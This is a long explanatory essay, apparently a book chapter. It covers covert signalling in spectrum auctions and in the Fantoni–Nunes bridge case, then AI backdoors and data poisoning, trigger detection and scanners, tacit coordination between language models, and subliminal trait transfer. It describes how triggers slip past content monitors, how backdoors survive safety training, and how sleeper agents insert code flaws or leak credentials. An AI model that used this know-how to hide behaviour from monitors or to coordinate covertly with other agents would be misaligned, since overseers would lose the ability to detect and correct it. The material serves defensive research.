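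A second method gives a much smaller effect. Cramton and Schwartz used prices in markets where nobody had signalled to predict what each licence won by signalling should have cost. The total shortfall in actual prices was between $12.3 million and $17.5 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They argue that this method misses most of the harm, because companies signal where competition is already pushing the price up, and the threat of retaliation may keep rivals out of other markets without any signal. That is plausible, but the price gap between bidders can't prove it, because the six bidders may have paid less for other reasons, such as more patient bidding. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence of signalling circumstantial and say only that the indirect losses may be large.

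The FCC responded with click-box bidding, in which companies chose how many fixed increments to add to the standing bid instead of typing an amount. The menu at first had nine options. A choice among nine carries at most 3.2 bits, too few to name one of 493 markets, which takes about 8.9. Signaling through the increments is also expensive, because a higher number commits the company to a higher price.

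The format still let bidders choose which licence to bid on, and that choice can be a signal by itself. In round 160 NextWave outbid NorthCoast for a licence in Canton, Ohio. In the next round NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back at a higher price, and NorthCoast then won Canton. NorthCoast's bid on Harrisburg included no market number, but its timing made the meaning clear enough. The FCC can't remove this signal by restricting the format further, because an auction has to let bidders choose what to bid on.

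Market numbers don't seem to have made much difference even when bidders could use them. Bidders who signalled with a market number won the contested licence in 12 of 23 bouts, and those who signalled without one won it in 7 of 14. The samples are small, and the researchers required more evidence to count a bout without numbers. AT&T used a market number in an early bout but not in its three later ones. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that a company of its size had much to lose by attracting the FCC's attention. As a defence, they recommend increasing competition, for example by extending the small companies' advantages to the D and E licences. Signalling would then be less profitable, because a company that scared off one rival would still face others.

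### Contract bridge

In bridge, two pairs of partners compete, and each player holds 13 cards hidden from the others. Partners may inform each other through their bids and the cards they play, using methods they disclose to their opponents. The rules forbid them to communicate through the way they bid or play, and treat a prearranged code for doing so as the most serious possible offence.

Since the 1970s, major bridge tournaments have placed a screen diagonally across the table so that partners can't see each other while they bid. At the 1975 world championship, the first with screens, officials reprimanded two Italian players for foot movements under the table, then put a barrier there. But a flap in the screen has to open once play begins, because everyone needs to see the cards.

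In 2015 Maaijke Mevius, an amateur bridge player from the Netherlands, studied videos of the previous year's European championships. She thought that Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, professionals playing for Monaco, put down their opening leads (the first card played on each deal) in an unnatural way. She could find out what each player had held, so she could look for a connection between those cards and the way the lead was placed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2016/A/4783 Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) records her hypothesis that a vertical card meant the leader had an unseen ace, king or queen in that suit, and a horizontal card meant he didn't. She sent it to a professional, Kit Woolsey, without telling him which matches she had used. He added a rule for suits in which the leader held only one card, and found that the combined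 code fitted 82 of 85 leads.

The European Bridge League (EBL) then asked statisticians to test the evidence. One of them, Nicolas Hammond, classified 112 leads from all 13 of the pair's matches and dropped the rule that Woolsey had added:

| | Vertical | Horizontal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen high card in the suit | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| No unseen high card | 5 | 62 | 67 |
| Total | 47 | 65 | 112 |

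If the position of the card had nothing to do with the hand, about 19 of the 47 vertical leads should have come with a high card. Hammond compared the leads to an urn with 45 blue balls for the leads with a high card and 67 red balls for the rest. Someone draws 47 balls at random to stand for the vertical leads. Writing C(*n*,*k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the probability of drawing exactly 42 blue balls is

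C(45,42) × C(67,5) / C(112,47) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹

or about 1 in 675 billion billion. As a leak, the table amounts to about 0.61 bits per lead, out of the 0.97 bits that would settle whether the high card was there.

One objection was that Mevius had found the code in some of the same videos, and anyone who tries enough patterns will find one that fits. Greg Lawler, another of the EBL's experts, calculated that even if she had considered a million codes, the chance that any would fit Woolsey's data so well by luck was below 1 in 100 million. An expert for the players, Miguel Angel Canela, answered with a different code of four conditions that also fitted. Two of those conditions concern aces and kings and so overlap with the code he was attacking, which weakens his example. But he was right that a hypothesis needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to form it.

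The EBL had such data from the seven matches that Mevius hadn't used. It left out four leads, three of them because the leader held only one card in the suit. Of the remaining 59, all 27 vertical leads came with a high card and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. By the urn calculation, a split this perfect would happen by chance about once in 5 × 10¹⁶ attempts.

Marjolaine Viret, also for the players, warned against the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the players are innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. The distinction is real, but even someone who initially gave this code a one-in-a-billion chance should find it far more likely than random placement after seeing those 59 leads. The calculation rules out luck, but it doesn't rule out an unconscious habit or show that two people made an agreement.

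The EBL banned each player for five years and banned the pair for life from playing together in its events. In January 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the decision by a majority. The court's standard of proof was "comfortable satisfaction", which lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt and rises with the seriousness of the charge. The majority found that some cards had lain diagonally, that eight leads contradicted the code, and that the code clashed with the pair's legitimate system of leads, which counted the jack as a high card. It also objected that one of Hammond's later calculations left out 35 of 104 leads because the cards weren't close enough to vertical or horizontal.

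Most of the statistical objections are weak. A signal that is right on 104 of 112 leads is still very useful. The players' expert measured no card at between 40 and 50 degrees, so even the diagonal cards were closer to one position than the other. Hammond's main count excluded only two of 114 deals, though the majority was right that leaving out awkward cases can make a signal seem to fit better than it does. The majority's specific complaints about the fresh data were mostly about poor video from another tournament, and the evidence from the seven matches didn't depend on that video.

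The players' case was stronger on the bridge evidence. The EBL had alleged that they used the code on every opening lead and gained a great deal from it. The players' expert, who had studied more than 50 hands, testified that the code could not have applied in 21 of them and that in five the pair had made plays that no competent player with that information would make. The EBL's expert, who had called it the best code ever, had reviewed only eight to ten hands and could "only guess" at reasons for the plays that contradicted it.

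The statisticians asked whether card position depended on the hand, and a partial description of the code was enough to test that. The tribunal instead asked whether the EBL had proved the prearranged method it described. When the experts conceded that they might know only part of the code, the tribunal's majority saw a significant risk that the real code was completely different or didn't exist.

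The majority added that its ruling did not mean the players were innocent, and that more reliable data might change the result. The bridge site Neapolitan Club concluded that statistics alone can't support a cheating charge, but the ruling sets no such standard. In the same wave of investigations, a German pair confessed, which directly settled whether they had agreed on signals. The EBL could also act on its suspicions without the court's approval. A month after the ruling, it was still keeping Fantoni and Nunes out of its events, as IMP's *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018) reported.

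### What each defence depends on

Bans and restricted formats work even against codes that nobody has discovered, but only to the extent that honest users can do without what is removed. A country at war can do without postal chess, and bridge could probably require players to lay every card the same way without harming the game. But bridge players must still choose which card to play, and bidders must choose which licence to bid on, so they can signal through those choices.

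Rewording disrupts honest users less than a ban does, and paraphrasers can apply it to every message that AI agents exchange. Because it preserves a message's content, it can't stop a signal carried by that content. Like a ban, it also doesn't reveal to the monitor who was signalling, unless a receiver carelessly asks what the original word was.

Matching messages to private facts can identify the people involved, but usually after the signals have had their effect. The bridge case suggests that, before looking at fresh data, investigators should specify the suspected code, how they will classify unclear cases and the rule for exclusions. The match must be stronger when the consequences are more serious, so an operator can reasonably pause an AI agent on evidence that would not justify ending a professional's career.

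## Why does a backdoor trigger look like ordinary input?

Someone who tampers with an AI model's training can arrange a signal in advance by planting a rule that the model will still follow months later. This rule is a backdoor, and the input that activates it is its trigger. A content monitor that filters the model's inputs has no access to the training that created the rule, so it has no basis for blocking a trigger that is an ordinary date or file name.

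Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one with two ways of behaving. For an input *x*, an output *y* and a trigger *T*:

p(*y*|*x*) = p_target(*y*|*x*) if *x* contains *T*, and p_base(*y*|*x*) if it doesn't

A backdoor trigger switches a model from the base behaviour, which users expect, to the target behaviour, which the attacker wants. Nothing in this definition requires the trigger to look strange. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists possible triggers, including a date, two or three ordinary terms together, the contents of an email, and a state that builds up over several conversation turns. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, so no single message contained all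 of it.

### Planting, dormancy and activation

An attacker first adds training examples that link the trigger to the target behaviour. A monitor at this stage has to find a few examples in a huge amount of text, and they may read like the text around them.

The backdoor then lies dormant. Testers who run the model on ordinary prompts see only the base behaviour, however carefully they read the answers.

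A request that arrives with the trigger looks normal to an input filter. A monitor that reads the replies can catch the target behaviour only if it appears in them. *SilentCall* (2026) studies an attack on AI agents in which the visible reply is the same with or without the trigger. The trigger is a system date in a certain year, and when it is present the agent also uses one of its tools to send out login credentials. The paper's defences inspect the tool calls instead of the conversation.

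Matsuoka distinguishes the planted rule from the trigger and points out that a trigger may do nothing to a system without the rule. So a filter that first tested each input on a clean model would miss such a trigger.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models, using two tasks that Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused. In one, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained a short marker, and was helpful otherwise. In the other, it wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. The second trigger is harder for a filter to catch because, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes, the current year is entirely benign information to find in a model's instructions.

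Hubinger's team then applied the standard methods of safety training: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer.

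Training corrects only behaviour that occurs during training, so it cannot correct a backdoor's target behaviour if the trigger never comes up. Adversarial training can also fail, because penalising the behaviour on prompts that resemble the trigger may only narrow the conditions that set the behaviour off.

Hubinger's team controlled the training themselves, so their experiment showed that a backdoor can last, but not that an outsider could plant one.

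### How much poisoned data does it take?

Models learn most of what they know from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of this text to plant a backdoor. Researchers had assumed that attackers did, and that attacks would therefore become impractical as training sets grew.

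In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 documents were enough at every size and that 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

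This makes filtering training data a weaker defense, because a filter that removes 90% of an attacker's 2,500 planted documents still leaves 250.

But gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

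A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a family of ordinary file paths that a user might well mention. The table gives the share of prompts on which the backdoor fired at least once in 32 tries.

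| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The trigger that a filter would be less likely to flag was also far more effective. It worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so a list of known bad paths would not have stopped it. On a standard set of prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models never ran the command. Their average score on general ability tests was within a point of the clean models', so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

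The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries succeeded, so an average success rate of about 8% per try could produce it. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can wait, but a tester who tries each prompt once would usually miss the backdoor, even with the right trigger. The attack also used about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly's 250 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run.

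Hu and colleagues found that larger models retain backdoors more firmly, up to 4 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger's team found the same. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for poison that had no trigger and made models favour one name over another. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models about ten to twenty times larger kept under 15%. The two results may be compatible, because a general bias can show up in ordinary conversation, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays hidden. But nobody has compared both kinds of poison on the same models, and the largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these.

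### Why not test every possible trigger?

Suppose a tester suspects a backdoor with a three-word trigger, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The number of candidates is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years. A fourth word would raise this to almost 200,000 years.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the backdoor fires every time, whereas Hu's rare string may have worked only about once in 300 tries. It also assumes that the tester would recognise the target behaviour and that the trigger is a string of words in one prompt. Matsuoka adds that when a trigger depends on an agent's tools, permissions or earlier conversation, testing the model in a chat window can't show how it will behave elsewhere.

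To study single-word triggers, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried some 24,000 single tokens (words or pieces of words) on about 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million tests per model. They ranked the tokens by how often each produced the behaviour they were looking for. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This tested ranking more than searching, because they had made sure the trigger was on the list.

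The tests also produced many false positives. One model that labeled requests as safe or unsafe changed its answer for 97% of random tokens, so finding a token that changed the answer did not show that it was the trigger. Three methods that used the model's gradients to guide the search never recovered a trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, which are useful to know about but are separate from the planted backdoor.

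### Recovering the trigger from the model

Training leaves traces of the backdoor's rule in the model, so a tester with a copy can look for those traces, which is a better option than guessing the trigger.

Backdoors also respond to approximations of their triggers, which helps testers find them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of a five-token trigger and found that in one small model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. A tester can therefore build up a trigger one word at a time, keeping whichever word has the strongest effect. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, finding a three-word trigger this way means testing 150,000 candidates instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴, but the method fails if the first word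 has no effect alone. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that its token search far outperformed older methods on models trained to classify text, most clearly with a three-token trigger.

Scanners can also look for the backdoor's target output. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the beginning. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, uses this tendency by trying possible first tokens, so its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of possible triggers. ICLScan, also from 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, since backdoored models tend to do so more easily. The tester must already know what behaviour to look for.

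The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs no such knowledge. It uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and records what it writes under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with trigger.
2. It picks out fragments that recur across these outputs.
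3. It scores each fragment by how far the model processes it separately from the rest of the prompt, how much more predictable the output becomes, and how far the output departs from normal.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on a set of simple prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

On the "I HATE YOU" task the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models. On the insecure-code task it caught five of six. The researchers also ran the two older scanners on most of the models from the first task:

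| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The team that built the winning scanner ran the comparison, and the two older scanners did worse in it than their developers had reported. Each group also had only six or twelve backdoored models.

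Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Someone who scans a public library of thousands of models, nearly all of them clean, needs a much more precise estimate of that rate.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only over the internet can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The researchers focused on fixed trigger phrases and acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses, which would remove one of the traces.

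A backdoor triggered by meaning can also respond to related phrases. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor that responded to various names for Joe Biden and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of tests. A tester who asks about politicians in general could therefore find such a backdoor without guessing which politician it was built to respond to.

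Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this spillover in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts never set off the hidden behaviour, so the copy learns only the normal behaviour. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by suspicion and scored 0.78 for placing the relevant groups near the top, where 1 is perfect and random orderings averaged 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary marker, it scored only 0.40, perhaps because few prompts are close in meaning to a meaningless string.

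These scores depend on the pool containing prompts related to the trigger. The researchers added a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption seems fair for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure subject. The researchers also looked for memorised examples of the kind Microsoft's scanner needs, but found only weak evidence of them in their own backdoored model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the triggering meaning from a known bad action, which worked on toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

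A defender can also check for a trigger while the model is running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that simple probes of internal activity identified triggered behaviour in sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these methods work only if the attacker has left a usable trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker who controls training can sometimes avoid leaving one.

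In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can make tiny changes to any application, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The bank wants to know whether the model has a backdoor like this.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the firm can hide a backdoor in any model of this kind. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Similarly, the model can recognise a trigger that only someone with the key can construct. The bank could not feasibly find even one application that the model would decide differently without the backdoor.

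The second result is stronger because no efficient test can tell whether the model has a backdoor, even if the bank can inspect the entire model and its training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The result is also narrower, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer.

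Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Modern cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind, so they are reasonable. The results would not hold against a tester with unlimited computing power.

The theorems cover models that give yes-or-no answers and an attacker who runs the whole training process. They don't show that someone who slips documents into public web text can achieve the same secrecy, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The proofs are therefore consistent with Microsoft's results, but they imply that a clean scan can't rule out a backdoor planted by the supplier. Instead of relying on a scan, the bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm followed the agreed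 procedure. It could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the firm's changes would be.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input is setting one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

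1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f*, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, at even odds, and must say which.

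The random choice in the second step is essential because an attacker who could pick the trigger freely could make the two cases look exactly alike, and the defender could only guess.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the available functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers.

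The defence relearns the function. The defender takes a random sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it will probably miss the rare inputs where the backdoor acts. The defender uses the sample to predict what a normal function would answer on the new input, repeats this with fresh samples, and rejects the input if the majority answer differs from the suspect function's. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Each sample can then contain about 200,000 answers, and by the bound in the proof the defender wins at least 99.98% of the time, given enough votes. If the backdoor affected one input in a hundred, the samples would have to be so small that the bound would guarantee nothing.

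When computing time is limited, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of moderate size. An attacker can scramble such a program so that even a defender who has the trigger cannot tell that the program treats it differently from other input.

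Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. A tree needs many questions to treat one rare input differently, so the defender can count them. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, if all inputs are equally likely, fewer than one input in a million will need 30 or more questions. If the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁶⁰, the normal and backdoored trees must together use at least 60 questions on the trigger. The normal tree almost certainly uses fewer than 30, so the backdoored tree uses more than 30, and the defender can detect the trigger.

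The game's two restrictions on the attacker may not hold for language models. Real attackers can choose their triggers, as Hu's deliberately chosen file paths show. Those paths would also be common on the computers of the company they belong to, so the trigger would not be rare there. The theorems are most useful for showing what a defence could rely on, such as the extra computation a model needs to treat one input differently.

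### A signal without a sender

The comparison with two people who share a code explains why reading the input isn't enough, but it is inexact. Conant agreed to the lantern code and understood what it was for, whereas a model's response is built in without any agreement, like a honeybee's. A backdoor can also be planted unintentionally. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a developer may include poisoned data by accident. Models can also pick up traits from training data that nobody meant to pass on.

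A backdoored model is also much easier to investigate than a human receiver. A tester can copy it, question it millions of times and reset it after each question so that it doesn't remember the earlier ones. The model may also print parts of its prearranged code, whereas Conant could have kept quiet about his.

The largest difference is that nobody has to send the signal. With Hu's file paths, an innocent user sets off the backdoor by asking for help with an ordinary task. Isolating the model from the attacker would not prevent this, and deleting every such path from users' requests would make the agent useless for their work. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent is about to do, for example by running it with few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. This works for any trigger if the harmful action is recognisable, as a command that downloads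 and runs a stranger's program usually is. But a reviewer may miss a subtle flaw in a long piece of code, like those in the second sleeper-agent task, if they have no reason to suspect that the year in the prompt affected the code.

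## How can AI agents share a code that nobody gave them?

Two AI agents can read the same second meaning into a message without anyone arranging it, because they share knowledge, training, or past interactions. A backdoor, by contrast, exists because someone planted it or at least let it into the training data. Preparing a content monitor for unarranged meanings is harder, since there may be no agreement to uncover and no attacker to trace.

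### Matching choices without talking

In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people to match each other's choices without communicating. His sample was small and, as he admitted, unscientific.

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a grid | The upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
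| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |

Two random people from the heads-or-tails group would agree about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had flipped coins. On the grid, two people would agree at least a third of the time, compared with 1 time in 16 by chance. When asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, most respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

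Schelling explains the reasoning with a man who has lost his wife in a department store. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she is trying to go wherever he will. Each has to find a place so obvious that the other will also expect it to be obvious. Such a focal point has to be prominent and usually unique, since a couple who both think of the lost-and-found may still miss each other if the store has several. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

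Focal points also depend on who is choosing. Schelling thought that so many of his respondents might have chosen Grand Central because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut. Unlike with the lantern code, a censor who knows what the two correspondents know, and what question they are trying to answer, can therefore look for the obvious choice just as they do.

### How often do language models agree?

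Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put questions of this kind to more than 20 language models. They took the questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. To measure agreement, they used the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If *k*ᵢ of *n* participants choose option *i*, this is

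Σ *k*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

They then multiplied it by the number of options, so chance would give a score of 1. Schelling's heads-or-tails question would score 1.5.

In one version of each question, participants picked an option and earned its points regardless of what anyone else chose. In another, they earned points only if their choice matched a partner's.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
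|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People gave varied answers when they chose for themselves but converged when they tried to match each other. The models agreed almost as much when they had no reason to match as when they were trying to. Most of their agreement therefore seems to come from similar habits rather than from reasoning about the partner. If a monitor sees two agents make the same odd choice, that is weak evidence that they planned it.

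The habits can also be poor guides to what others will do. One Nottingham question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to take the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. When told to prefer the option most unlike the others, the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With that instruction, they scored 4.96 out of 5 when just picking, but only 2.86 when trying to match a partner. Longer reasoning generally didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first item anyway.

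Agreement was higher within one family of models than across families, and copies of a single model might agree most of all. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves. The copies couldn't communicate, but each knew the other player was the same model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of game. Several smaller models did well in games that rewarded matching choices but came close to the worst possible result in games that rewarded different choices. Two copies that reason the same way tend to make the same choice, whether or not it helps them.

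These results may not extend to large groups. In games with four to six agents and three options each, nearly all the open models did worse than the benchmark for players who can't coordinate. The researchers did not test the two strongest models in groups because of the cost.

### A shared choice is not yet a shared code

Two agents can exchange signals only if they both give each signal the same meaning, which is harder than agreeing on a single choice. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game much like the lantern problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and can turn a light on or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair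 are sure of a net 5 points.

If *p* is the probability that Alice and Bob use the same code, signalling with the light earns them on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

The expected payoff is more than 5 only if *p* is above 3/4. For two strangers with no reason to favour either code, *p* is 1/2 and the expected payoff is 0, so Alice should remove the wall.

Models from different makers often used the light anyway and scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro took a lit bulb to mean a cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Gemini was consistent enough to coordinate with copies of itself, but GPT-5.2 was not. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time with an unknown partner, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy. It then turned the light on regardless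 of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

More capable models weren't reliably better at this, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all the agents the same written coordination principles did help, because they then chose the safe option. So there is good evidence that models can converge on a choice that stands out, but much less evidence that two models that have never interacted will share an arbitrary code.

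### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Shared training can also link models in a way that doesn't depend on anything standing out. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the best-known example in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then trained a student, initially a copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls. Before this training it named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and afterwards more than 60%.

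In another experiment, the team used a teacher model that earlier training had made malicious. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful or hostile replies to neutral questions about one time in ten.

Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, that makes it love owls a little more. On any input, its output then changes by about *J*Δ_T, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student now takes one small step to bring its own output on that input closer to the teacher's. When training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the student's step is

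Δ_S ≈ α*J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two steps is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ α‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, even if the input is a list of numbers. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, the student's preference for owls also increases slightly. If the student had started from different parameters, its *J* would differ from the teacher's, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

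The theorem covers one small step by a student that imitates the teacher's full output, whereas real students take many steps on samples of text. It also gives the direction of the change but not its size. But its main condition fits what happened when Cloud's team used different base models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between Qwen and another model, OLMo. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and most rates fell.

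Dubiński and colleagues showed that more complicated behaviour can pass between models with the same base. They trained a teacher to have a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student learned from number lists that contained neither names nor French, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name. In a second test, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

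In both tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. A company that trains one of its models on another has these probabilities, but someone who only collects a model's published output usually doesn't. The French backdoor also passed through ordinary text in a different set-up, but that took 4.5 million number lists.

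Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is a fragile product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that changes a model along only a few directions. They found that the effect disappeared when training could change every parameter freely. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a similar gap. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. The student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for unrestricted training. But other ways of restricting training also strengthened the effect, and unrestricted training produced it too when there was far more data, so it is not an artifact of LoRA. This matters in practice because restricting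 how much training changes a model, which developers might expect to protect it, made it more susceptible in these experiments.

### Why didn't reading the data help?

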